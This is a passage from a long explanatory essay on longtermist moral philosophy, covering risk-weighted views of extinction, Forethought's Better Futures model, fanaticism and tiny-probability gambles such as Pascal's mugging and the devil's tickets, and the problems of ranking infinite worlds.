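| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
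| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Under the ordinary rule, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion years of happy life, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Under the cautious weights, the miserable future counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one, so donating to an imaginary "Quiet End Foundation", which works for a painless end to humanity, is better than donating to prevent extinction.

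Pettigrew extends this from cautious people to everyone. He describes a climber leading seven others roped to her. Five of the eight would risk serious injury to reach the summit, and three would rather go down. He thinks she should go down, which suggests that when we take risks on behalf of others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too.

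Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest a different explanation of the climbing case. The leader may have to turn back because it is wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent, whatever their attitude to risk. They also show that deferring to future people's attitudes can imply that, whichever option we choose, we should have chosen the other. Suppose a woman can have a child now or a different child later. The first would grow up cautious and have either a very happy or a very unhappy life. The second would grow up to love risk and would certainly have a fairly good life. If she has the cautious child, that child's attitude favours having had the other, but the risk-loving child's attitude would favour the gamble of having had the first.

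Their more damaging reply is that, even for someone desperate to avoid a long miserable future, making that future happy or middling is better than causing extinction. It therefore makes more sense to work against permanent tyranny or factory farming. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a real Quiet End Foundation could not do its job, because few people would agree to stop having children. The realistic ways to hasten extinction, such as war or reckless AI development, would also make a miserable future more likely.

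The result also depends on how unlikely Pettigrew makes the long happy future. If survival is certain and a good future is nine times as likely as an equally large bad one, the same function gives the good one a weight of 0.85 and the bad one 0.15, so survival is still much better than extinction. Pettigrew does not recommend extinction. He expects many readers to take his result as a reason to reject the longtermist's moral assumptions, and remains agnostic himself.

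### Is a better future worth more than a safer one?

MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, take a middle position in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025). They assume that the future will be good on balance if we survive, but not nearly as good as it could be. In their model, the expected value of the future is the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, multiplied by the value of the future if we do. They call the two factors Surviving and Flourishing. *Introducing Better Futures* puts Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent of the best we could feasibly achieve:

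- As things stand: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent
- With no risk of catastrophe: 1 × 0.1 = 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points
- With the best feasible future if we survive: 0.8 × 1 = 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points

On these numbers, there is 36 times as much to gain from increasing Flourishing as from preventing catastrophe. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

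Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably doing badly in other ways too. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and Flourishing at 1 per cent. If you learn that your work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that you live in the badly run world. The future you saved is then worth 1.9 per cent of the best one in expectation, about a fifth of the 10 per cent you would get by averaging the two worlds.

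These arguments reject the view, which supports much work on existential risk, that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to ideal. If that were true, we would need to do little more than survive. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues instead that mediocre values, institutions and distributions of power could become fixed this century, and that we could influence which ones do. MacAskill suggests working to prevent extreme concentrations of power, give AI systems good values, and settle how people will govern space and what rights digital beings will have.

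Nobody can close the whole gap between 10 and 100 per cent, so the factor of 36 matters only if a given effort closes a similar fraction of the gaps in Flourishing and Surviving. MacAskill regards this assumption as the weakest part of the case. A government or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic by itself, but rules for space or AI rights need wide agreement, and early work on them may be obsolete before anyone uses it. He therefore claims only that Flourishing is in the same range of priority as Surviving.

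The series mostly leaves aside futures worse than nothing, but MacAskill does not dismiss them. In a note to *Introducing Better Futures*, he estimates that suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. In the nine-to-one example, survival would be clearly good at the low end of that range and slightly bad at the high end. He still suspects that improving good futures matters more than preventing s-risks, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than created suffering and because s-risks are hard to reduce.

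### Why most longtermists stop before this step

The simplest reason most longtermists don't make this move is that they expect future happiness to exceed suffering by a much larger factor than any extra weight they give to suffering. They can regard s-risks as terrible and worth some effort to prevent, and still want humanity to survive.

Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes recent philosophers who think that humanity's existence has value of its own, beyond the welfare of future people. If that value is large, a future might have to be very bad before extinction would be better. Pettigrew is unconvinced. He thinks we value humanity for what it can do, such as create art and love one another, and that it would do little of this in a long, miserable future.

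Preventing extinction also has a political advantage, because almost everyone wants to live. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), one participant pointed out that many more people will join an effort to prevent extinction than an effort to change the values of the far future. This wider support is a reason to expect faster progress on survival, but it also leaves work on the future's values more neglected, so it isn't a decisive reason to prefer work on survival.

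The most damaging doubt among people who work on s-risks is whether they can tell if their work helps or harms. In January 2025 Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk, after six years of believing that s-risks were the most important thing to work on. He had come to think that we are clueless about whether efforts to reduce s-risks lead to less suffering or more, and the centre's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view. The new leaders took the problem seriously but kept the mission. Clifton moved part of his time to funding animal welfare, though he was not confident that this work escaped the same doubt.

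## Should tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what we do?

Plenty of people can follow the calculation that makes a 2.5 × 10^-40 cut in the risk of extinction as good as a billion dollars of bednets, find no mistake in it, and still refuse to act on it. Anyone who would act on it, however small the probability became, accepts two premises beyond expected value itself:

- There is no limit to how good an outcome can be.
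- No probability above zero is too small to count.

Together these lead to fanaticism, the view that we should give up any sure good for a tiny probability of a large enough good. Philosophers use the word as a technical term, not to describe a person's temperament.

### Fanaticism, anti-fanaticism and the ground between

Tarsney treats the positions as claims about what rationality requires:

- **Fanaticism:** take any sure good and any probability above zero. There is some greater good such that you must prefer that probability of getting it to the sure good.
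- **Anti-fanaticism:** for at least one sure good and one probability, you must prefer the sure good to that chance of anything else, no matter how wonderful.
- **Permissivism:** rationality requires neither preference.

Suppose you can choose between a hundred years of happy life for certain and a gamble with one chance in 10^100 of an even better life, and instant death otherwise. A fanatic thinks you should gamble if the better life is good enough. An anti-fanatic thinks you should refuse at odds like these, whatever the prize. A permissivist can agree that refusing is reasonable without thinking that everyone has to refuse. People can easily miss this middle position because they tend to assume that an argument against fanaticism is an argument for anti-fanaticism.

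On a matching view about harms, any sure loss is worth accepting to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough disaster. So people who put s-risks first face the same question as people who want to fill the galaxy with happy minds.

### The mugger and the button

In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a stranger who threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people unless you give him five dollars. He is almost certainly lying. But if you give his story any fixed probability above zero, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying him the better bet. In Bostrom's 2009 version, a mugger talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an enormous reward the next day, and the problem is now known as Pascal's mugging. A natural reply, which is probably right, is that we should believe the mugger less the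 more he promises. But this protects you only if your belief shrinks at least as fast as his promises grow, and the rule of maximizing expected value doesn't guarantee that it will.

A gamble with much better odds can end in the same place. In March 2022 Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a game much like the button that Sam Atis refused to press, with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's largest donors. (A jury later convicted him of fraud.) He said that he would play, provided the second world was really worth as much as the first, and that he would keep playing. If the world is worth 1 at the start, the game goes like this:

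| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 × 10^-30 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.2 |

After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840. Even so, the expected value of playing another round is always 2 per cent higher than that of stopping.

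You can refuse to press the button without taking a view on fanaticism. You might think it's wrong to gamble with eight billion people's lives without their consent, or that a second Earth would add less value than the first. To isolate the question about probability, we need a case where one person gambles only with her own future.

### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of giving you ten years. You accept. He then offers a hundred years, and again the chance of success falls by only one part in a thousand. He keeps offering similar swaps, multiplying the prize by ten each time.

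| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by almost ten. It would seem absurdly cautious to turn down ten times as much life because the chance of getting it falls by a tenth of a per cent. But someone who accepts 50,000 trades has swapped a certain year of life for almost certain death that night.

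Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** the last ticket is better than the first, and more generally any sure thing is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something big enough. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** somewhere along the line you should refuse a trade, even though the chance barely falls and the devil can make the prize as large as he likes.
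- **Non-transitivity:** each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Francis's *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, gives more everyday examples. It would be timid to go without toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party to celebrate tomorrow's possible lottery win.

Few people choose non-transitivity. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, but less money. Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitivity and are not inclined to accept it, so the main choice is between recklessness and timidity.

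### Why not just be timid?

Suppose a timid person thinks that a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number. A raffle offers a 10 per cent chance of triggering a rescue that saves 1,000 people. It would surely be better if the rescue saved 10,000 people in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 in the other case. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and a 0.1 per cent chance of a rescue that saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the timid person is wrong. To avoid that conclusion, she has to deny that one of the changes was an improvement, even though each multiplies the number saved by ten in 99 per cent of rescues and lowers it by one in the rest.

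Timidity also makes our choices depend on things we cannot affect. Suppose a person is timid in the same way about creating happy lives, and there is a 9.9 per cent chance that 1,000 happy people live in a distant galaxy. We can do one of two things here:

- Create 1,000 people with a probability of 0.1 per cent, in a case where the galaxy is empty.
- Create a vastly larger number with a probability of 9.9 per cent, in the cases where it is inhabited.

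Creating the larger number looks far better, because it offers 99 times the chance of many more lives. But if we also count the people in the distant galaxy, the choice is between a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 people and a 9.9 per cent chance of vastly more, and the timid person has already said that the second is no better. So she has to let people she can never reach, who may not even exist, change her mind about an easy decision.

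### Wilkinson's defence

Hayden Wilkinson thinks the consequences of rejecting fanaticism are bad enough to make fanaticism the better choice. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) starts with a case named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to donate. One charity will certainly save a person from malaria. The other studies how to build computers out of positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, your donation might let blissful minds go on living indefinitely. Suppose the chance of this is one in 10^100. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is against funding the research, but he concludes that funding it is better. His example involves infinitely many lives, but his defence of fanaticism requires only a large enough finite number.

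He gives some reasons to distrust the intuition. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results show that we handle small probabilities badly, but they are weaker evidence about the Dyson case. The jurors missed a difference they would have agreed was important, whereas a person who refuses to fund the positronium research may understand the odds perfectly well.

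Wilkinson's other arguments, one of which concerns scale, don't rely on intuitions about the gamble itself. Suppose you think that no prize with a one-in-a-million chance is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If some gamble with those odds is still better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying every payoff by 1,000 reverses your ranking, although the odds and the proportions are the same as before. If no such gamble is better than even a certain minute of happiness, then your ranking must contain a sudden jump. There must be two almost identical probabilities such that saving 10^80 people at the lower one is no better than a moment's pleasure at the higher one.

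His most surprising argument is that our uncertainty about the past, including life in ancient Egypt, can favor long shots. The total value of the world includes the past, and nobody knows exactly how much happiness or misery the past contained. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous gain, and you want the world's total value to reach some level. Saving one life makes the difference only if the world would otherwise be no more than one life short of that level. If your uncertainty about the past is spread over millions of lives, this is very unlikely. The long shot gives you a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the level from much further away. When the uncertainty is wide enough and the prize big enough, the long shot is at least as likely as the sure thing to reach whatever level you choose, and for some levels it is more likely.

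That makes it the better option under a principle called stochastic dominance. The principle is hard to deny because it only requires us to prefer an option that has at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. So someone who rejects fanaticism and sees no advantage in the long shot when she knows the past must still take it when she is unsure enough about what happened in Egypt.

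Wilkinson then considers uncertainty about the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation we know less about. Suppose years of digging would tell you exactly how much value it contained. Adding a known amount to both options should not change how you rank them, so you would be choosing the long shot now while knowing that you would no longer prefer it, whatever the archaeologists found.

This works only if the uncertainty is of an unusual kind. Wilkinson's example is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so fat that it has no average. If the choice is between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving vastly more, a curve with a spread of about a million lives is wide enough. Our uncertainty about the universe might have this shape, though our uncertainty about the Indus Valley probably doesn't. Wilkinson cites Tarsney's earlier argument that a reasonable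 person's uncertainty about how many planets have life is wide enough to make many one-in-a-billion long shots worth taking, and probably some with much worse odds. If that is right, a person who rejects fanaticism in principle will still have to take many of the gambles she hoped to avoid.

### A gamble with no fair price

The technical case against fanaticism goes back to an eighteenth-century puzzle, the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. You get $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first toss adds $1 to the expected payout (1/2 × $2), the second adds another $1 (1/4 × $4), and so does every possible toss after that, so the expected payout is infinite.

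In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, who values each extra dollar as much as the last. She thinks a ticket for this gamble is worth more than any finite sum. But the ticket is certain to pay out a finite sum, so it must be worth less than anything better than every finite sum. Nothing Lin could pay is therefore worth exactly as much as the ticket, even if she could offer an infinite sum or something other than money, such as true love.

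Lin can also lose money for nothing. She owns one St Petersburg ticket, and a stranger across town offers her $100 to swap it for another of the same kind, based on a different coin. The round trip by taxi will cost $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that his ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more than any finite sum to her, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever his ticket had won, and she could have known this before she left. In a variant, she pays $50 to avoid finding out what her own ticket has won.

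Fanatics can't avoid this problem by giving up expected value. Beckstead and Thomas use recklessness to build a similar gamble. The first prize is so large that a one-in-two chance of it is better than some sure thing. The second is so large that a one-in-four chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, and so on. A gamble offering all these prizes at those odds is better than any result it could have, so whatever you win, you would rather give it back and play again. No casino could offer such a gamble, but a fanatic has to prefer any chance of facing one, however small, to any finite good.

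Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, uses a related gamble against the distant-galaxy argument. That argument assumes that if one option is better than another, it is still better when we add the same unaffected lives to both. Russell takes a lottery W that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives at St Petersburg odds. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but always create one life fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is better than either. But we can use an extra coin to decide when X and Y pay out:

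| Extra coin | First heads | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Toss 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | Toss 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | Toss 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | Toss 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

If distant lives make no difference to the ranking, then W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the totals are the same in every row, and the pattern continues forever. So we have to give up stochastic dominance, the assumption that distant lives make no difference, or the idea that only the number of happy lives matters. Russell's 2021 draft gives the full proof, which adapts a result by the statisticians Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane.

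This weakens the case for fanaticism without refuting it. Russell finds that the general principles behind Beckstead and Thomas's argument and the Indus Valley argument count against fanaticism, while restricted versions of them, combined with some stronger assumptions, support it. A fanatic can say that the principles hold only for ordinary gambles, but then she has to explain why principles that seem obvious stop applying in just the cases where they count against her view.

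### What if value has a ceiling?

The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, or on how much weight value gets in risky choices. Imagine that the worth of *n* extra years of life is *n*/(*n* + 100). This rises with every year but never reaches 1. Multiplying by the chance that each of the devil's tickets works gives:

- 3 trades (1,000 years): 0.906
- 4 trades (10,000 years): 0.986
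- 5 trades (100,000 years): 0.9940
- 6 trades (a million years): 0.9939

A person with these values stops after five trades, with a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 happy years. That seems sensible, and many economists think this way.

Problems arise close to the ceiling. Consider two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion happy years would bring you close enough to the ceiling, you would prefer the first bet, because the extra second of misery would outweigh the extra happy years. This happens even though neither bet involves a tiny probability.

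A ceiling on the value of the whole world is harder still to believe. If wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be near its limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add almost nothing. A ceiling can also favour acting on very unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was as good as the present. A far-fetched theory holds that the past was dreadful and somebody faked the records. The utopians can choose an action that helps everyone alive if the records are true, or one that helps only a few people if the theory is true. If the records are true, the world is already near its ceiling and more help adds little, so the second action may be better even though the theory is almost certainly false.

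Anyone who likes the idea of a ceiling also has to ask how sure they are that there is one. Some philosophers think we should handle uncertainty about ethics as we handle uncertainty about facts, by weighting each theory and adding up the results. But if one theory in the sum has no ceiling, neither does the total, however small that theory's weight. On this approach, a person who gives fanaticism the slightest credence has to act like a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this may be a reason to reject the approach. One alternative is to follow the theory that seems most credible.

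### Ignoring the smallest chances

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). According to Wilkinson, Monton argues partly that you only live once, and nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-billion bets to average out. Wilkinson replies that this is a better argument about your own life than about morality, since how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, whose unlikely bets will sometimes succeed.

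A rule of ignoring every very improbable outcome fails because sometimes all the possible outcomes are very improbable. When a pack of cards is shuffled, for example, each possible order has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, so the rule would ignore them all. A better version ignores only the extremes, such as the best and worst 0.001 per cent of the possible results, except to break ties.

That leaves the problem of where to set the threshold. With a threshold of 0.001 per cent, you would ignore a 0.00099 per cent chance of saving 10^80 people but give up almost anything for a 0.0011 per cent chance of saving enough people. You could make the threshold less arbitrary by letting the weight given to a probability fall gradually to zero, but any probability that still has some weight can justify any sacrifice if the payoff is big enough.

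Small risks also add up. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of dying on a 500-mile car journey at about one in a million. A driver who ignored risks that small would never wear a seat belt, though her risk over a lifetime of driving is far from negligible. The natural answer is to judge the policy of wearing a seat belt instead of judging each trip separately. That works well for seat belts, but it is less clear whether a donor should count her ten dollars alone or with everybody else's.

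### Tarsney's impossibility result

All these proposals aim to satisfy the anti-fanatical intuition without absurd results elsewhere. Tarsney argues that nobody can fully satisfy it. He has in mind a broad form of anti-fanaticism that also covers small changes in the probability of something already fairly likely. On this view, for some sure improvement and some small enough probability, you should always prefer the improvement to moving that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart they are. He shows that this conflicts with three principles:

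- **Acyclicity:** your preferences should not go round in a circle.
- **Minimal dominance:** if one outcome is better than another, you should prefer getting the better one for certain to getting the worse one for certain.
- **No best or worst outcome:** any outcome could be at least slightly better or slightly worse.

Suppose an anti-fanatic will spin a wheel with a million equally likely slots and save the number of lives written in the slot where it stops. Every slot starts at 1,000,001. Someone offers to add one life to every slot if he can remove 1,000,001 from one of them. She accepts, because she always prefers saving one more life for certain to a one-in-a-million shift in the odds. He makes the same offer for each of the other slots in turn, and she accepts every time. Each slot has then gained a million lives and lost 1,000,001, so she will save exactly 1,000,000 people wherever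 the wheel stops. She was guaranteed to save one more than that at the start, so by minimal dominance she must prefer her starting position, which makes her preferences circular.

The same pattern is easier to see with three slots:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the second | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After the third | 3 | 3 | 3 |

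This argument doesn't depend on exotic gambles, fat-tailed uncertainty or any view about distant galaxies, so it is more persuasive than most arguments for fanaticism. An ordinary ceiling on value and the rule of ignoring extremes are both compatible with it, but only because neither rules out fanaticism in every case. One could go further and hold that beyond a certain point, better outcomes give no extra reason to choose them, so that two trillion happy lives are no more worth choosing than one trillion. This avoids the circle by giving up minimal dominance, but Tarsney finds it not at all plausible. He is slightly more open to accepting the circle. Someone who ignores only differences in probability below 10^-15 would need at least 10^15 steps to go round it, so she would be hard to exploit.

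Tarsney's result doesn't show that fanaticism is true. Deriving even a weak form of fanaticism from the same premises requires assuming that a rational person can rank every pair of options, which Tarsney doubts. The weak form is also compatible with a ceiling on value. He therefore recommends permissivism, and in particular allowing people to have no settled preference between a sure improvement and a remote chance of something far better. Someone without that preference can take the sure improvement at almost every turn of the wheel and still refuse the final trade, because her earlier choices now commit her to preferring what she has. Tarsney admits that his only reason for favoring this view over fanaticism is that fanaticism is so hard to believe.

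### Who accepts it?

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks every alternative is worse. He counts Pascal, Derek Parfit and the philosopher Alan Hájek among its few other defenders, and suspects that most people who accept its conclusions do so only because expected value theory implies them. Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen seems to be an example.

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because they find its implications incredible. Bostrom presented Pascal's mugging as a reason to think that something had gone wrong, and Monton changed the decision rule to avoid such results. The economist Robert Aumann, whom Tarsney quotes, favoured a ceiling on utility for the same reason. He thought that risking death for one chance in 10^100 of a better life was "about as hard to swallow as the idea of infinite utility". MacAskill also distrusts expected value when probabilities are this small.

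Others have not taken a side. Beckstead once treated even a weak form of fanaticism as a fatal objection to a moral theory, but in a later paper he and Thomas call recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity all "deeply unpalatable". Russell rejects two of the best arguments for fanaticism as they stand, but says he does not know whether it is true. The journal *Ethics*, which published Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism, published Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) in January 2025.

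## What changes if the universe is infinite?

The devil's tickets all offered a finite number of happy years, however large. The next step adds the premise that our acts have a nonzero probability of affecting infinitely many people or infinite value.

Infinite ethics, the study of how to compare such outcomes, addresses a possibility that science takes seriously. We can see only part of the universe, but current data suggest that space is either flat or curved in a way that, in the simplest models, makes it infinite. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many planets. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) thinks it likely that there are infinitely many people, some happy and some miserable. The physicist Sean Carroll calls the size of the universe an open question.

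Even if the universe contains infinitely many people, our acts may not affect infinitely many of them. *On infinite ethics* (Carlsmith 2022) describes two ways they might. One is that new physics might let our descendants build computers that can carry out infinitely many operations, or create "baby universes" that never end. Carlsmith finds this hard to rule out completely.

The other route relies only on mainstream cosmology and an unusual theory of choice. Suppose you can spend $5,000 on saving a life or on a family holiday. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people very like you face very similar choices, and your donation is strong evidence that they donate too. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act that you would most like to learn you had done, so your donation counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. Carlsmith takes this route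 more seriously than the first.

### Does anything we do make a difference?

Bostrom calls the most immediate problem "infinitarian paralysis". If the world already contains infinite happiness and infinite misery, then in the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding or subtracting a finite amount changes nothing. If what matters is the total, it makes no difference whether you cause a genocide or prevent one. Bostrom doubts that even the most hardened utilitarian would accept this.

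Other theories have the same problem. Average welfare is as hard to change as total welfare, and a theory that gives some weight to the overall amount of welfare gets no guidance from that consideration. Someone can respond to Pascal's wager by saying that she doesn't want heaven infinitely much, but a person who thinks the value of a world is the sum of the value of its parts has no similar reply, because her own theory implies an infinite total.

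There may not even be a total, because the result can depend on the order in which we count the same people. Say infinitely many people have a welfare of +2 and infinitely many have −1. If we count one happy person, then two unhappy ones, and so on, the running total goes 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and never settles. If we alternate happy and unhappy people, it rises without limit, and if we count three unhappy people for every happy one, it falls without limit.

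The usual repair is to count only the difference an act makes. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, give an example along these lines:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to +1, so the first world is better. Nearly every proposal in the field includes this principle. A version for uncertain choices lets us ignore everyone whose prospects are the same whatever we do. Saving a life is then worth as much in an infinite universe as in a finite one.

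This seems a good answer to paralysis and has few drawbacks, but it applies only when the differences have a definite sum. If an act helps infinitely many people and harms infinitely many others, the sum again depends on the order of counting, so the principle can't be used to judge the act.

### Must an infinite prize always win?

Carlsmith imagines a finite world in which everyone is miserable, and two buttons. The blue button is certain to create a utopia that lasts trillions of years. The red button might create a utopia that never ends, but the chance is one in Graham's number, which has too many digits to write out in the observable universe. Any nonzero chance of infinite value has infinite expected value, so maximizing expected value favours the red button.

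A fanatic about finite prizes still has to weigh the odds, because a prize of a given size stops being worth pursuing once its probability is low enough. A fanatic about infinite prizes will pursue one at any probability above zero. She presses the red button even if someone has overestimated the chance a trillionfold, and even if pressing it is also certain to torture any number of kittens. She presses it even if the prize is just one lizard, barely conscious and slightly happy, floating in space for ever, because the lizard's happiness also adds up to infinity.

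She also can't reply that such choices never come up, because they do as soon as she gives any credence to an infinite payoff. A credence of exactly zero would mean that nothing could ever change her mind, not even God appearing with the buttons. The same problem affects ordinary forecasts. If there is any chance that you will live for ever, your life expectancy is infinite, though in practice everybody ignores this.

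Carlsmith expects the right answer about huge finite prizes, whatever it is, to work for infinite ones too. He is more troubled that someone who decides to care only about infinities won't know how to do it. She might, for example, rank worlds with infinite pleasure and finite pain at the top, worlds with infinite pain and finite pleasure at the bottom, and worlds with infinite amounts of both in between. She would then maximize the probability of a top world minus the probability of a bottom one.

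In one possible heaven, infinitely many people live in bliss for ever, but each once gets a speck of dust in the eye. Infinitely many specks make infinite pain, so this heaven belongs in the middle group. So does a hell where everyone suffers for ever but once gets to lick a lollipop. Under the rule, she should swap the heaven for the hell in return for a tiny chance of the lizard. Utilitarians often accept strange conclusions because their theory at least gives clear answers and always leads to more net pleasure. Carlsmith thinks they lose that consolation in cases like this.

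### Why are infinite worlds so hard to rank?

The difficulty comes from two principles that nearly everyone accepts in finite cases:

- **Pareto** (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto): if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for some and worse for none, it is the better world.
- **Neutrality:** it doesn't matter who has which life. If we can pair everyone in one world with an equally well-off person in the other, with nobody left over, the worlds are equally good.

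Carlsmith adapts an example in which the same people exist in both worlds, and 1 stands for a good life:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A: every fourth person | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| World B: every second person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

By Pareto, B is better. Persons 3, 7, 11 and so on gain, and nobody loses.

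We can now pair the people in A with the people in B. The first person with a good life in A is paired with the first in B, the second in A (person 5) with the second in B (person 3), the third in A (person 9) with the third in B (person 5), and so on. Neither list runs out, so everyone with a good life has a partner. The same method pairs everyone else. By neutrality, the two worlds are equally good, which contradicts Pareto. With only 100 people, A would have 25 good lives and B would have 50, so 25 people with good lives in B would have no partner, and there would be no conflict.

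Most philosophers who write about this keep Pareto. Giving it up would mean not caring whether we help infinitely many people without making anyone worse off. Neutrality also implies that if infinitely many people are already suffering, adding infinitely many more doesn't make things worse. But A and B look like the same distribution of lives, only assigned to different people, and Carlsmith finds both principles appealing.

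Pareto can even conflict with itself. If a room holds a different person in each generation, forever, each could live 100 happy years or 1,000 slightly less happy ones. The longer lives are better overall for every person, but the shorter ones are better at every moment. To apply Pareto, we have to decide whether people or moments take priority, and Carlsmith chooses people.

### What do the repairs cost?

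#### Expanding regions

The most popular repair uses the layout of the universe. In 1997 the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed drawing a bubble around some point, letting it grow, and comparing the welfare inside it in the two worlds. If one world eventually pulls ahead by some definite amount and stays ahead, wherever the bubble starts, that world is better. If the people in A and B stand in a line, B is better by this test, with 500 good lives among its first 1,000 people compared with 250 in A.

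The drawback is that it now matters where people are. Bostrom shows this with a hotel that has infinitely many rooms. In one arrangement, every two happy guests are followed by an unhappy one. In another, every happy guest is followed by two unhappy ones. Under the bubble method, the first arrangement is better, but the guests could turn the second into the first just by swapping rooms, without leaving any room empty or making anyone happier.

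Carlsmith describes a worse case, in which planets in an endless line, each with its own utopia, are ten light years apart and somebody moves them to nine light years apart. There are now about 100 utopias within 900 light years of the first planet instead of 90, and about 1,000 within 9,000 light years instead of 900. The gap keeps growing with distance, so the bubble method implies that moving the planets would be worth adding any finite number of hellscapes, even though none of the inhabitants would notice the move.

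The method can also violate Pareto, as a case from the philosopher Amanda Askell's doctoral thesis shows. Infinitely many people live on infinitely many islands. In the Balmy world, three out of four people on each island are happy, and in the Blustery world three out of four are sad. The bubble favours Balmy, and so would most of us. But the people could fall into three infinite groups:

| Group | In Balmy | In Blustery |
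|---|---|---|
| X | Happy | Happy |
| Y | Sad | Happy |
| Z | Sad | Sad |

In Balmy, each island holds three people from X and one from Y or Z. In Blustery, each island holds three people from Z and one from X or Y. Both worlds have room for everyone. Blustery is better for everyone in Y and worse for no one.

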